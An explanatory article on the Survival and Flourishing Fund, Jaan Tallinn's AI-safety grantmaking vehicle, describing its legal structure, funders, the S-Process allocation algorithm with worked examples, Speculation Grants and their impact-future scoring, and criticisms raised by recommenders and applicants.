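# The Survival and Flourishing Fund: Jaan Tallinn's Grantmaking and the S-Process

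## What the fund is, who runs it and whose money it distributes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) helps donors choose among organisations working on the long-term survival and flourishing of humanity and other sentient life. Most recipients work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. SFF began in 2019, and most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype. Its grants totalled about $152 million by the end of 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*.

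The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls itself a "virtual fund", is more like a selection committee than a foundation. It ran roughly two rounds a year until 2023 and has run about one a year since. Each round is a cycle of applications, evaluation and recommendations. Donors, called Funders, provide the money for each round. They and SFF's organisers choose a new group of outside evaluators, called Recommenders, who read the applications and estimate how valuable money would be to each applicant. The S-Process, which combines discussion with an algorithm, turns those estimates into grant sizes.

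Funders can depart from the S-Process's recommendations. In the second round of 2023, for instance, the process recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tallinn had already decided on his own to give the group $1 million, which replaced the recommended amount (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

### The legal parts

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that it "is not a grantmaking entity" and distributes no grants, so someone else must hold the money and send it.

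For charities, that is usually a donor-advised fund. A donor who opens one gives money to a public charity, normally takes the tax deduction straight away, and later advises the charity on where the money should go. The charity legally owns the money and has the final say, though it usually follows the advice. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Reimagined Philanthropy* (2024) lists donor-advised funds, private foundations and charitable trusts among the options for wealthy givers. A donor-advised fund spares the donor the work of setting up and running a foundation.

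SFF's donor-advised fund, held at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, is also called SFF. Early announcements list "SFF" as a Funder with grants of its own because they are referring to this account. According to the current guidance, SFF makes no grants, but there the name refers to the website and the process around it.

Companies instead receive funding through Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), either as an investment or as a "non-dilutive" grant, for which they give up no shares. SFC is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. It also develops the S-Process software, and its main client is Tallinn. Ethan Ashkie, a software engineer, joined SFC as a product manager in 2023 and became its chief executive later that year. He now oversees the software, the philanthropy and the day-to-day operations behind SFF's rounds.

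In the results of the second round of 2023, for example, the SFF column lists $893,000 for the Center for AI Safety, a charity. The SFC column lists $397,875 for its sister organisation for political advocacy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, with no receiving charity. Both sums were Tallinn's money. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, Tallinn also pays for all Speculation Grants, the fast grants that SFF arranges before a round ends, with most going through the donor-advised fund and some through SFC.

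### One grant from application to payment

AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers to the field work on research projects in teams, applied to the 2025 round. Like every applicant, it had to fill in an online form that is both an entry for the round and a request for a Speculation Grant. It received a Speculation Grant of $20,000. The request matters because over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026). A Recommender can add an application that lacks one, but rarely does.

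Twelve Recommenders then worked in three groups, or tracks, each with its own budget and theme. They have to skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, but they need not evaluate each one fully. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) records that the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent concentrations of authority, recommended $200,000 for AI Safety Camp. The Main Track and the Fairness Track recommended nothing for it. Of the $200,000, $110,000 was a Matching Pledge, which Tallinn pays only as the camp raises money from other donors. The $20,000 from the Speculation Grant counted towards the total.

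The payee was Ashgro, Inc., a charity acting as AI Safety Camp's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that takes in donations for a project without charity status, keeps the accounts, and is legally responsible for how the project spends the money. A donor-advised fund needs a sponsor to receive the grant because American tax law penalises payments from these funds to individuals and makes payments to anything other than a recognised charity cumbersome. An unincorporated project also has no legal existence, so it cannot sign an agreement or open an account itself. SFF therefore requires independent researchers to have an agreement with a sponsor before they apply. A project can change sponsors, as AI Safety Camp did, whose 2021 grant went through Rethink Charity.

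The sponsor rule seems to come more from how grants are paid than from reluctance to fund individuals. In 2024 SFF set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications, and SFC processes its payments. That year's list includes a $200,000 "unconditional gift" made directly to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, without a charity as intermediary. In its early years SFF also had a sister body, Survival and Flourishing Projects, which made smaller grants to individuals, according to the EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing*.

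A round takes six to eight months from launch to the announcement of results. After approval, a charity typically receives its money within about 20 business days, although checks by the donor-advised fund can add one to three months. SFF asks for no reports, although the paying body may ask for its own, and SFF generally does not follow what grantees do with the money. This spares small organisations a good deal of paperwork, but it also means that SFF gathers little systematic evidence about whether its recommendations were good, apart from what Recommenders learn when a grantee applies again.

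### From BERI to SFF

SFF took over work that Tallinn had funded through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, started BERI to help people studying existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In March 2017, the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, gave the new organisation $14,838. The Long-Term Future Fund's write-up, *March 2017* (2017), described BERI as a provider of administrative help, expert consultation and technical support. BERI was independent of any university so that it could serve several research groups at once and move faster than a university office.

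BERI also began passing Tallinn's donations on to other organisations. It later announced that it would hand this work to separate charitable bodies. Critch would oversee the transfer and probably stay on as an independent adviser to Tallinn, while BERI would keep the individual grants tied to its own research collaborations. In 2019 BERI's programme for grants to organisations gave SFF about $2 million in starting funds, which had come from Tallinn.

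SFF's first two advisers were Critch and Eric Rogstad. Rogstad, a software engineer, had co-founded Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas, and had sat on BERI's board. The opening round, in the third quarter of 2019, made six grants totaling $880,000, all from SFF's own account. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) named five of the next round's six Recommenders: Critch, Rogstad, Alex Flint, Alex Zhu and Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong. That round formally had two Funders, with SFF's account supplying $920,000 and Tallinn $1.09 million, but they were less separate than they appeared because Tallinn's donations had seeded the account.

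BERI's board does not run SFF, though people sometimes assume it does. The two organisations remain close, and Critch still volunteers as BERI's president. BERI received $549,000 in the 2026 Main Round for its own work and serves as fiscal sponsor for several other grantees, including the Oxford China Policy Lab. In the first round of 2021, SFF listed $898,000 of Tallinn's money for Critch's research at the University of California, Berkeley. SFF publishes all of this in its grants list and staff biographies, but the circle is still small, and Critch, who set up the fund and co-developed its method, has also been one of its larger beneficiaries.

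### Jaan Tallinn as donor and investor

Tallinn was one of the engineers who built the internet calling service Skype, and its sale to eBay in 2005 gave him the money to invest in other technology companies, including two leading AI developers. He was an early backer of DeepMind, now part of Google, and in 2021 he led the first large funding round of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

His views shape SFF's rounds without fully determining them. He publishes a statement of philanthropic priorities, and SFF gives it a "guiding role", while leaving Recommenders free to support applications that fall outside it. The statement carried weight even when he had company. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021)

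, a notice for a round that Tallinn shared with another donor, pointed applicants to his priorities alone, as those of the largest Funder.

In 2024 Tallinn put about $2.7 million into a special round on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices built into AI chips that could enforce limits on their use. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another's security before they release new models. Outside AI, he is the Funder in 2026 for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with an estimated $2 million to $4 million.

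Tallinn profits when AI companies grow, yet he funds groups that want AI development slowed or stopped. His stake in Anthropic could bias his grantmaking by leading him to steer money away from the company's fiercest opponents. The grants list gives some evidence against this. It lists him as the source of $1,017,000 in 2026 for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems. A few such grants cannot rule out subtler effects on which critics get funded, but a donor protecting his shares would be unlikely to make them.

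The other worry is that the investments may have sped up the race that the grants are meant to restrain, which is harder to answer with a list of grants. Tallinn has said in interviews that he invested partly to keep safety concerns in front of the people building the technology. He has also conceded that a safety-minded laboratory still adds a competitor. Whether the tradeoff was worthwhile depends on what Anthropic would have become with other early investors, which nobody can observe.

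Grantees have a more practical reason to care about his portfolio. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, another large donor, are both heavily exposed to AI, so a crash in the industry would also shrink the money available for safety work. One commenter replied that this might not matter much, because funding would be far less useful if AI had stalled.

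### The other Funders

Until 2026, donors other than Tallinn played a minor part. The amounts below are sums of the individual grants in SFF's published list.

| Funder | Rounds | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb | 2020-H1 to 2021-H2 | $993,000 |
| The Casey and Family Foundation | 2021-H2 | $500,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2023-H2 and the 2024 chip round | $2.5 million |
| Blake Borgeson | the 2024 chip round | $400,000 |
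| Dustin Moskovitz | 2026 Main Round | about $29 million |

McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave close to $250,000 in each of four consecutive rounds. *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists him as a Funder beside Tallinn and SFF's own account. That account stopped appearing as a separate source after that round. The Casey and Family Foundation made a single grant, to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, received SFF grants in 2019 and 2020 before becoming a Funder. Together, these donors and Borgeson supplied about $4.4 million over five years, roughly 3% of the $152 million.

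In 2026, Moskovitz became the first Funder other than Tallinn whose money could rival Tallinn's. He co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and with his wife, Cari Tuna, he has been the main funder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*. When SFF invited applications for 2026, it named only Tallinn as Funder and expected the Main Round to distribute between $14 million and $28 million. The final total was $63.64 million. Tallinn's share, about $34 million including Matching Pledges, exceeded the top of the estimate by itself, and Moskovitz accounted for nearly half of the total.

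## How the S-Process turns judgements into grants

Funders set their budgets at the end of a round, after seeing which grants their money would fund, so the total can differ widely from the estimate. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million after estimating between $10 million and $20 million. The "S" in S-Process stands for simulation. Recommenders specify in advance how they would spend any budget, and the software calculates which grants would result from each way of dividing money among the Recommenders. A Funder considering adding another $1 million can therefore see exactly where it would go before deciding.

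Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process, considers this its main attraction for donors. He told Chen in *podcast austin and oli on funding and incubating projects* that SFF has not explained the process clearly, although Critch has made some good YouTube videos about it and SFF now has a demonstration app. Chen, who follows grantmaking closely and had just applied for SFF money, said he still didn't quite understand it.

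### A round in order

In 2021 Tallinn drew up a list of possible Recommenders and asked them whether they wanted to take part. He looked for varied perspectives and a mix of new and returning people, and made the final selection partly at random. A round has six to twelve Recommenders, and usually three to six of them have served before, according to a reply to *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026), an essay comparing the method with an ordinary foundation.

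The Recommenders first read through the list of applicants, nearly all of which already hold a Speculation Grant, and declare any conflicts of interest. The group votes on each conflict. A recused Recommender may answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stays out of the discussion and cannot give the applicant money.

Each Recommender then draws a marginal value function for every applicant they evaluate. This is a curve showing how much good one more dollar would do at each level of funding. In 2021 the software built the curve from three settings:

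- the value of the first dollar;
- the last useful dollar, meaning the amount of funding at which more money would do no further good;
- the curvature, which makes the value fall early, late or at a steady rate between those two points.

With no curvature, the function is a straight line. If *v* is the value of the first dollar and *L* is the amount beyond which more money is no longer useful, the next dollar for an applicant that already has *f* dollars is worth *v*(1 − *f*/*L*). The curve can never rise, on the assumption that an applicant pays for its best work first. This assumption suits an established group better than a project that needs $300,000 before it can start.

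The 2021 list also included an imaginary applicant called "hold". Money given to it went back to the Funders for later rounds, so a Recommender who thought the remaining applicants were weak could value "hold" above them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who was a Recommender that year, each Recommender would have returned a substantial part of the $9.6 million if they had controlled all of it. Together they came close to spending it all because they favored different applicants.

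Most of the discussion happens in three or four long meetings. The software has a matrix of disagreements, which shows where the Recommenders' curves differ most, and a flow chart of how money would currently move from Funder to Recommender to applicant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says Recommenders choose topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many as they like. Recommenders keep revising their curves between meetings, and the software locks the curves at the end of the last meeting.

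The Funder reads the Recommenders' notes, can watch recordings of the meetings, and draws the same kind of curve for each Recommender. The curve shows how valuable it would be to let that person direct the first dollar, and how quickly the value falls as they direct more. In 2021 the Recommender with the most money directed about twice as much as the one with the least. The gap can be much wider. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected the three Recommenders on the Freedom Track to direct between $2 million and $4 million in 2025, but they directed $13.99 million. The Funder can also adjust individual grants by hand before they become final.

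### The algorithm

Once everyone has drawn their curves, the calculation is simple:

1. Start with every applicant at zero.
2. Pick the Recommender whom the Funder values most for the next $1,000.
3. Give that $1,000 to the applicant this Recommender values most at its current level of funding, counting money from all the Recommenders.
4. Move the applicant and the Recommender along their curves.
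5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The Recommenders take turns if the Funder values them all equally. Suppose that Recommenders A and B have $400,000 to distribute among applicants X, Y and Z, in steps of $100,000 to keep the arithmetic simple. All the curves are straight lines. The table gives the value of the first dollar, with the last useful dollar in brackets.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
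| A | 10 ($500,000) | 7 ($500,000) | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 ($500,000) | 9 ($300,000) |

A goes first and gives $100,000 to X, which lowers A's value for X from 10 to 8. B then gives $100,000 to Z, which lowers B's value for Z from 9 to 6. On their second turns, A still values X above Y (8 to 7) and B still values Z above Y (6 to 5), so each gives another $100,000 to the same applicant as before. X and Z end up with $200,000 each, and Y gets nothing, although it is the only applicant that both A and B like.

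Averaging the two sets of curves gives a different allocation. The first dollar is now worth 5 at X, 6 at Y and 4.5 at Z. Y gets the first $100,000, and the value of its next dollar drops to 4.8. X gets the second, and its value drops to 4. Y gets the third $100,000 and Z gets the last. Y ends up with $200,000, and X and Z with $100,000 each.

The big steps exaggerate the contrast. In steps of $1,000, Y would receive about $57,000 under turn-taking and $200,000 under averaging. Y's grant also depends heavily on the size of the budget. If the Funder in the original example added another $200,000, A and B would each give their share of it to Y.

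Turn-taking has the advantage of not requiring a common unit of value. If B multiplied every number by ten, B would still rank the applicants in the same order at every step, so the grants would stay the same. Averaging everyone's numbers instead would shift the grants sharply towards B's preferences.

### One enthusiast is enough

X gets its money because A is keen, even though B gave it a zero. SFF intends this, and explains in its announcements that the system generally favours things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund over things that every Recommender is excited to fund.

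The danger is what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides, and that member may well be mistaken. Mowshowitz complained that the 2021 process hardly distinguished between a Recommender who found an applicant unimpressive and one who thought it would do serious harm. He suggested letting people enter negative values. He also wanted the system to begin by funding any organisation that most Recommenders would have supported on their own, which would help Y in the example.

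At the start of that round, any Recommender could veto a grant's appearance on the public list, although the applicant would still get the money. The Recommenders voted unanimously to give up this veto, because anyone who had it and didn't use it would seem to endorse every grant on the list. SFF now marks objections with asterisks beside the grant. One asterisk means that a Recommender wished to disendorse the grant publicly, and two mean that two or more did.

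In 2025 only Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, had two asterisks. It still received a recommendation of $667,000, including $559,000 from the Main Track, which shows that objectors can't block a grant. It is weaker evidence that a single enthusiast can secure one, because SFF publishes totals for each track and several of the six Main Track Recommenders may have liked the company. The other $108,000 came from an average of everyone's curves, so support across the group was not negligible.

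That average is called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant that appeared in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). SFF weights the real Recommenders' curves so that each has equal influence, which deals with the problem of units. In 2025, the Synthetic Mean Recommender directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the money.

Its choices look a lot like Y. The largest grant was $676,000 to FAR AI, a safety research group that got $243,000 from the three tracks together. The second largest was $431,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which got nothing from the Main Track and $7,000 from the Freedom Track. Both groups had also asked for Matching Pledges, which raise an applicant's score, so broad support may not fully explain these grants. Still, the feature seems to help some organisations that many people like but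 few put first. It covers only a tenth of the budget, so the basic rule remains in place.

There is a good case for that rule. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* mostly lists a foundation's advantages, such as acting quickly, keeping a grant private or attaching conditions to it. But the essay accepts that bureaucracies drift towards caution and a single point of view, and that funding the best ideas from several perspectives is generally good. Habryka adds that foundation staff share a reputation and so have reason to show the donor a united front, whereas Recommenders with different worldviews criticise one another's evaluations. The essay's author is unconvinced, because Recommenders who compete for a Funder's money also have reason to tell him what he wants to hear. Both incentives are probably at work. The Funder gets more criticism than a foundation would give him, but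 he still has to judge who is right.

### Conflicts of interest

Recusal hurts an applicant less under these rules than it would under a majority vote, because any other Recommender can still support the applicant. But it can still reduce the applicant's funding. Mowshowitz had to sit out the decisions on Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 and believed that Lightcone lost a decent amount of money as a result.

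The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk of human extinction from AI, was a harder case in 2025. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, were two of the six Main Track Recommenders. MIRI received a recommendation of $1,607,000, one of the largest in the round. Only $46,000 of this came from the Main Track, and the other $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track.

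This is the pattern one would expect if Bourgon and Soares had stayed out of the decision. Their four colleagues on the Main Track may still have thought well of MIRI. All the Recommenders draw on the same running total, so once the Freedom Track had put in over a million dollars, the next dollar was worth less on everybody's curves. It is also impossible to tell from the figures whether months of working alongside two MIRI leaders made the Freedom Track's Recommenders more sympathetic to MIRI, and a vote to keep those leaders out of a discussion would not remove any such sympathy.

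MIRI was to receive half of a $593,000 grant as fiscal sponsor of the Eisenstat Research Program, and the Main Track recommended $251,000 of that grant. A sponsor cannot freely spend money it holds for a project, so this is a much weaker conflict of interest than a grant to MIRI itself.

### Why it pays to ask for more

After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz bluntly advised applicants to apply, ask for a lot of money, and have a credible account of how they would spend it. The straight-line curve explains why asking for a lot helps. Suppose that a Recommender's money runs out when the next dollar is worth 5, and that an applicant's first dollar is worth 10. The applicant will get half of what the Recommender thinks it could use. If that is $200,000, it gets $100,000. If it persuades the Recommender that it could find some use for $400,000, it gets $200,000, even though its best work hasn't changed.

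In 2021, a Recommender could correct for this by setting an extreme curvature, so that the value stayed high until $200,000 and then collapsed. Mowshowitz considered that a hack, and a rather dishonest one if the curves were meant to represent real beliefs. Later software accepts any curve that never rises, so a Recommender who believes the value plateaus and then drops can now draw that. This fixes the problem with the curve's shape, but it does less about anchoring, the tendency of a large request to make a large grant seem reasonable, or about the pressure on an organisation to spend a big grant quickly so that it can justify asking for another.

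Middling applicants also benefited from the narrow range of values entered. Mowshowitz thought that honest estimates of impact would differ between organisations by factors of ten or more, but nobody entered values that far apart. In the example above, with no other money coming in, A would switch from X to Y once X had $150,000. If A had valued X's first dollar at a hundred times Y's, X would have received $495,000 before Y got anything.

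In 2021 there was plenty of money relative to the number of applicants the Recommenders knew and trusted, so they mostly checked whether applicants met basic requirements rather than ranking them against each other. An applicant needed a recognisable theory of how it would do good, some sign of competence and no obvious way of causing harm. Being known to the Recommenders helped a great deal, because they had little time to investigate strangers. One organisation lost funding over a doubtful calculation of its own impact, which it had not corrected when someone pointed out the problem. Mowshowitz worried that these habits discouraged ambitious projects that would probably fail, and favoured organisations inside the effective altruism movement.

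### Leaving a favourite to someone else

Recommenders, too, may be tempted to act strategically. Suppose two recommenders each have $100,000 to direct, and both would give it first to the same small charity, which needs only $100,000. If one pretends not to care about the charity, the other will fund it, and the first can direct the whole $100,000 to a second choice. If both do this, the charity may get nothing.

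In his conversation with Chen, Habryka answers that the Funder decides last. If the Funder suspects that a Recommender has ranked a good applicant low to save money, the Funder can send less through that Recommender. A Recommender who does this also risks not being invited back. Mowshowitz saw plenty of chances to act strategically in 2021, but he entered his real opinions and felt sure the others had done the same.

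This safeguard is reasonable, but it relies on the Funder noticing. SFC's app records every edit, so a late fall in someone's curve would be on record. But so would the edits of an honest Recommender who changed their mind after a meeting, and the meetings are meant to change people's minds. The written notes are probably a better guide, because inventing a convincing reason for disliking a charity is harder than lowering a number.

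### The reading burden

The S-Process depends on Recommenders knowing something about the applicants. SFF asks them only to skim most applications. Habryka overstates this requirement a little when he calls it "insane" that SFF wants every Recommender to read every application. He would rather let people specialise.

Even so, Recommenders have a heavy workload. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by one of that year's Recommenders, complains that SFF promised a 30-hour commitment but the required tasks took much longer. One task was to score between 150 and 200 applications for interest in an hour, which allows about 20 seconds for each. The author read none of the applications in full, and other Recommenders often relied on AI summaries. SFC's staff replied that Recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but needed to form opinions on only 50, and that the app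 let them divide up the deeper investigations. Even if Recommenders spent all 30 hours on those 50, they would have only 36 minutes for each and no time for skimming or meetings.

Tired or inexperienced Recommenders may also draw curves that don't match their opinions. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, one experienced Recommender's curves initially assigned no value to giving any applicant more money once it had $1.7 million, and the Recommender changed some of the curves after the author objected. A commenter who might have been that Recommender thought the figure made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the criticism.

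The author would like shorter applications that Recommenders would actually read. SFC's staff fear that a shorter form would attract more careless applications and leave less attention for the careful ones. In 2021, after seeing six- and seven-figure grants made on the basis of a few hours' research, Mowshowitz instead proposed hiring people to investigate every applicant before the Recommenders begin.

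That would cost money, though perhaps not much compared with the sums at stake. Lightcone once ran its own S-Process round, Lightspeed Grants, and paid five evaluators $20,000 each, according to a comment by its chief executive in *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*. The round also took about eight months of staff time. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants that SFF included in its own results, so the evaluators' fees were roughly 1% of that amount.

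## Speculation Grants: fast money judged afterwards

SFF offers Speculation Grants to groups that may not be able to wait for the next round to open and then another six to eight months for it to finish, such as a group that needs to keep a researcher on the payroll. A single person, called a Speculator, can approve a grant. Speculators typically have budgets of $400,000 each. The next round's Recommenders judge their choices afterwards, and Speculators who chose well get bigger budgets.

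SFF does not guarantee a decision date, but a Speculator can approve a grant as soon as a week after the request. SFF says most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month.

The programme began in 2022 with about 20 volunteer Speculators and a combined budget of roughly $4 million. By February 2025 there were about 40 Speculators with $20 million, so the average budget had grown from about $200,000 to $500,000. Eighteen have agreed to let SFF publish their names. They include Mowshowitz, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Critch and Habryka, who designed the system together.

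The early grants show how much freedom Speculators have. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* lists two grants totalling $340,000 to the Language Model Safety Fund, as well as $30,000 for the Eugene Math Circle and $20,000 for the Cave Exploration Society. The fund cautioned that individuals, not a committee reflecting its values, had picked these grants, and that some might not fit its long-term vision.

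### When the round catches up

A Speculation Grant is an advance on whatever the round later recommends. If the round recommends more than the applicant has already received, it adds the difference; otherwise it adds nothing. Both cases occurred in 2025, one involving METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the other the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute.

| | Speculation Grant (*Y*) | Round's recommendation (*Z*) | Added by the round | Total |
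|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $120,000 | $548,000 | $428,000 | $548,000 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 | $0 | $235,000 |

METR's extra $428,000 was a Matching Pledge, so it wasn't guaranteed. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute kept $150,000 more than the Recommenders thought it should have. SFF doesn't count such an excess against later grants, and it recommended another $126,000 for the institute in its 2026 round.

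The Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that in 2025 some organisations on its list of recommendations received more in Speculation Grants than the round later recommended for them. It put this excess at $0.59 million, out of about $7.7 million in Speculation Grants to listed organisations. The real cost of overruled choices was probably higher. Seven listed organisations account for the full $0.59 million, so the figure leaves out any applicant that received a Speculation Grant but no recommendation. There were probably some of these, since Recommenders had about 120 proposals to skim that year and the list has only 88 entries.

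### How a Speculator's budget grows

SFF tracks each Speculation Grant with what it calls an impact future. Its value, like that of a financial future, depends on a later event, which here is how favorably the grant is later judged in the round. The Speculator receives no money, and the budget is only a spreadsheet entry recording how far SFF plans to follow that person's suggestions.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains the arithmetic with an imaginary Speculator called Alice:

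1. Alice has a budget of $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her $150,000.
2. When the round ends, the software works out how much that $50,000 was worth to the Recommenders. It measures this in "first dollars". The most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives in the round counts as $1, and no other dollar can count for more. Suppose the Beta Institute's first $50,000 is worth an average of 66 cents per dollar. The grant is then worth 33,000 first dollars.
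3. Tallinn chooses a total amount to put back into the Speculators' budgets. SFF divides this by the first-dollar value of all the Speculation Grants under review, which gives a settlement factor. In the example, the factor is 3.
4. Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, so her new budget is $249,000.

The factor matters as much as Alice's judgement. If Tallinn had chosen half as much, the factor would have been 1.5, and the same grant would have returned $49,500, leaving her $500 worse off than when she started. The programme grows whenever Tallinn puts back more than the Speculators spent, so its growth to $20 million is evidence of his confidence in it, but not of how well the grants turned out.

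Alice also gets back more per dollar from small grants, because the calculation counts each grant as the applicant's first dollars, which are the most valuable. Suppose the first dollar to an applicant is worth $1 and the value falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. A $20,000 grant is then worth an average of 95 cents per dollar, and a $200,000 grant only 50 cents. With a factor of 3, Alice gets back $2.85 for each dollar of the small grant and $1.50 for each dollar of the large one. Someone trying to build up a budget therefore does better by making many small grants, even when one applicant urgently needs a large sum.

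Many Speculators are also Recommenders. At least five of the nine Recommenders SFF named in 2025 were also Speculators: Soares, Mowshowitz, Bálint Gyevnár, Irene Solaiman and Nell Watson. Without a safeguard, they could enlarge their own budgets by drawing generous curves for groups they had already funded. SFF therefore excludes a Recommender's curves when it values that person's own impact futures. Recommenders can still argue for those groups in meetings and influence how their colleagues value them.

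### Predicting the panel

The word "impact" is a little misleading, because Recommenders judge a Speculation Grant months after the Speculator approves it, when most research projects have few results. SFF generally doesn't track what grantees do later. Alice's budget grows if she predicts what the next Recommenders will like, regardless of what the Beta Institute eventually achieves.

Alice usually has to predict this without knowing who the Recommenders will be, since SFF invites a new group for each round and a Speculator can approve grants before the next round has opened. One advantage is that she can't tailor her choices to one Recommender's tastes. But not knowing the panel probably also favours groups that any plausible panel would recognise.

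The scoring of losses may create a worse incentive than the scoring of gains. Recommenders could not enter negative values in 2021. If that is still true, a grant they consider harmful hurts Alice's budget no more than one they consider useless. She could then raise her expected budget by funding a project with a small chance of impressing them and a large chance of doing damage.

No quick fix is obvious. SFF could wait several years for real results, but the budgets would be frozen for most of that time. They are already tied up for long periods. A Speculation Grant had to be approved by 6 May to count in the 2026 Main Round. One approved the next day has to wait for the following round, whose results, on a similar timetable, would come in September 2027, sixteen months later.

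Alice can also ignore the incentive, because SFF tells Speculators that they may spend some or all of their budgets on things the round is unlikely to value. Speculators who do this get a smaller budget next time, so over the years people who agree with the Recommenders will tend to control more of the money.

### The ticket into the round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* required applicants, for the first time, to request a Speculation Grant to be eligible for the round. SFF discarded applications that came without a request. An applicant that requested a grant but did not receive one had no guaranteed place in the round, although Recommenders could still evaluate it.

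The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of evaluated applications had a Speculation Grant. This isn't the success rate for getting one, because most applications that Speculators turn down never reach the evaluation. The figure would be high even if Speculators turned down nine out of ten applications.

Recommenders do use their exception. Of the 88 recommendations listed for 2025, six have no Speculation Grant beside them, including $600,000 for the Civic AI Security Program. When a commenter pointed out the exception in 2026, Habryka thought it was a recent change, but it was at least two years old. He would not feel comfortable telling applicants that a Speculation Grant is optional in any meaningful way, and that still seems right as practical advice.

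Many of the grants seem to serve more as a way into the main funding round than as emergency funding. In 2025, 43 of the 82 Speculation Grants listed were for $40,000 or less. The Future Society, an AI policy group, received $10,000 and then a recommendation of $336,000. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, received $20,000 and then a recommendation of $754,000. Groups of that size are unlikely to have depended on the advance.

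Speculation Grants are a weak filter because only one of about 40 Speculators has to like an application, and admitting it costs that person little. This helps explain why Recommenders faced about 200 applications in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, still viewed SFF positively after four rounds as a Recommender, but thought the process was clearly breaking down under the load. Requiring a minimum grant of, say, $50,000 to admit an applicant would presumably make Speculators choosier, though small projects would suffer most.

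The double role also makes the application confusing. Habryka complained to Chen that applicants have to explain why they need money quickly even if they don't, because otherwise they can't enter the main round. He said they also have to repeat their answers across several forms and a Google Doc, and can lose a grant by forgetting something. He had tried for years to get this fixed. Chen, whose organisation, Manifund, also acts as a fiscal sponsor for other applicants, called the application process the most complicated he had ever seen. He did like the unrestricted grants, and thought the Speculation Grants came fairly quickly.

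The complaint was justified in 2024, when applicants had to finish a long-form document, link to it in a second form, wait for an email with an identification number, and enter that number in a third form to request the Speculation Grant. By 2026 SFF had combined the request with the main form, so some of what Habryka describes may reflect the older system.

### The 2026 dispute over advocacy groups

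Habryka's most serious complaint is that SFF stopped all Speculation Grants to advocacy organisations during the 2026 round. He told Chen that about 25 groups had expected money under the usual process and then learned they would not get it this way. He guessed that this delayed $5 million to $6 million, though he said the figure could be anywhere between $3 million and $10 million. He knew of one grant of $500,000.

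These are one man's estimates, and the central one looks high compared with the year before. It works out to $200,000 or more per group, while the average Speculation Grant on the 2025 list was about $94,000. Budgets may have grown since, or advocacy groups may have been relying on unusually large grants.

Habryka describes the money as delayed, and the results of the round support this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $1,497,000 for PauseAI Global in the 2026 Main Round, counting both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money, and another $38,000 for PauseAI Deutschland. Campaigners could evidently still win large grants. But Speculation Grants are supposed to prevent delays of several months, and a small group that has hired people because it expected a grant may not last until the autumn.

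He also objects to a rule on violence. By his account, SFF permanently bars anyone who does something that looks even remotely like advocating violence, including making a joke in which a fictional character advocates it. He fears that the rule will make people afraid to speak freely and let them use it against political opponents.

SFF's published guidance for the 2026 round doesn't mention a rule on violence or an exclusion for advocacy, and it invites proposals for "policy advocacy" on climate change and "legislative advocacy" for animals. Any restriction on AI campaigners must therefore have come from somewhere else, and applicants who read the guidance would not have expected it. Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, has since published *What to Expect from SFC*, an update that covers the company's approach to risk and autonomy.

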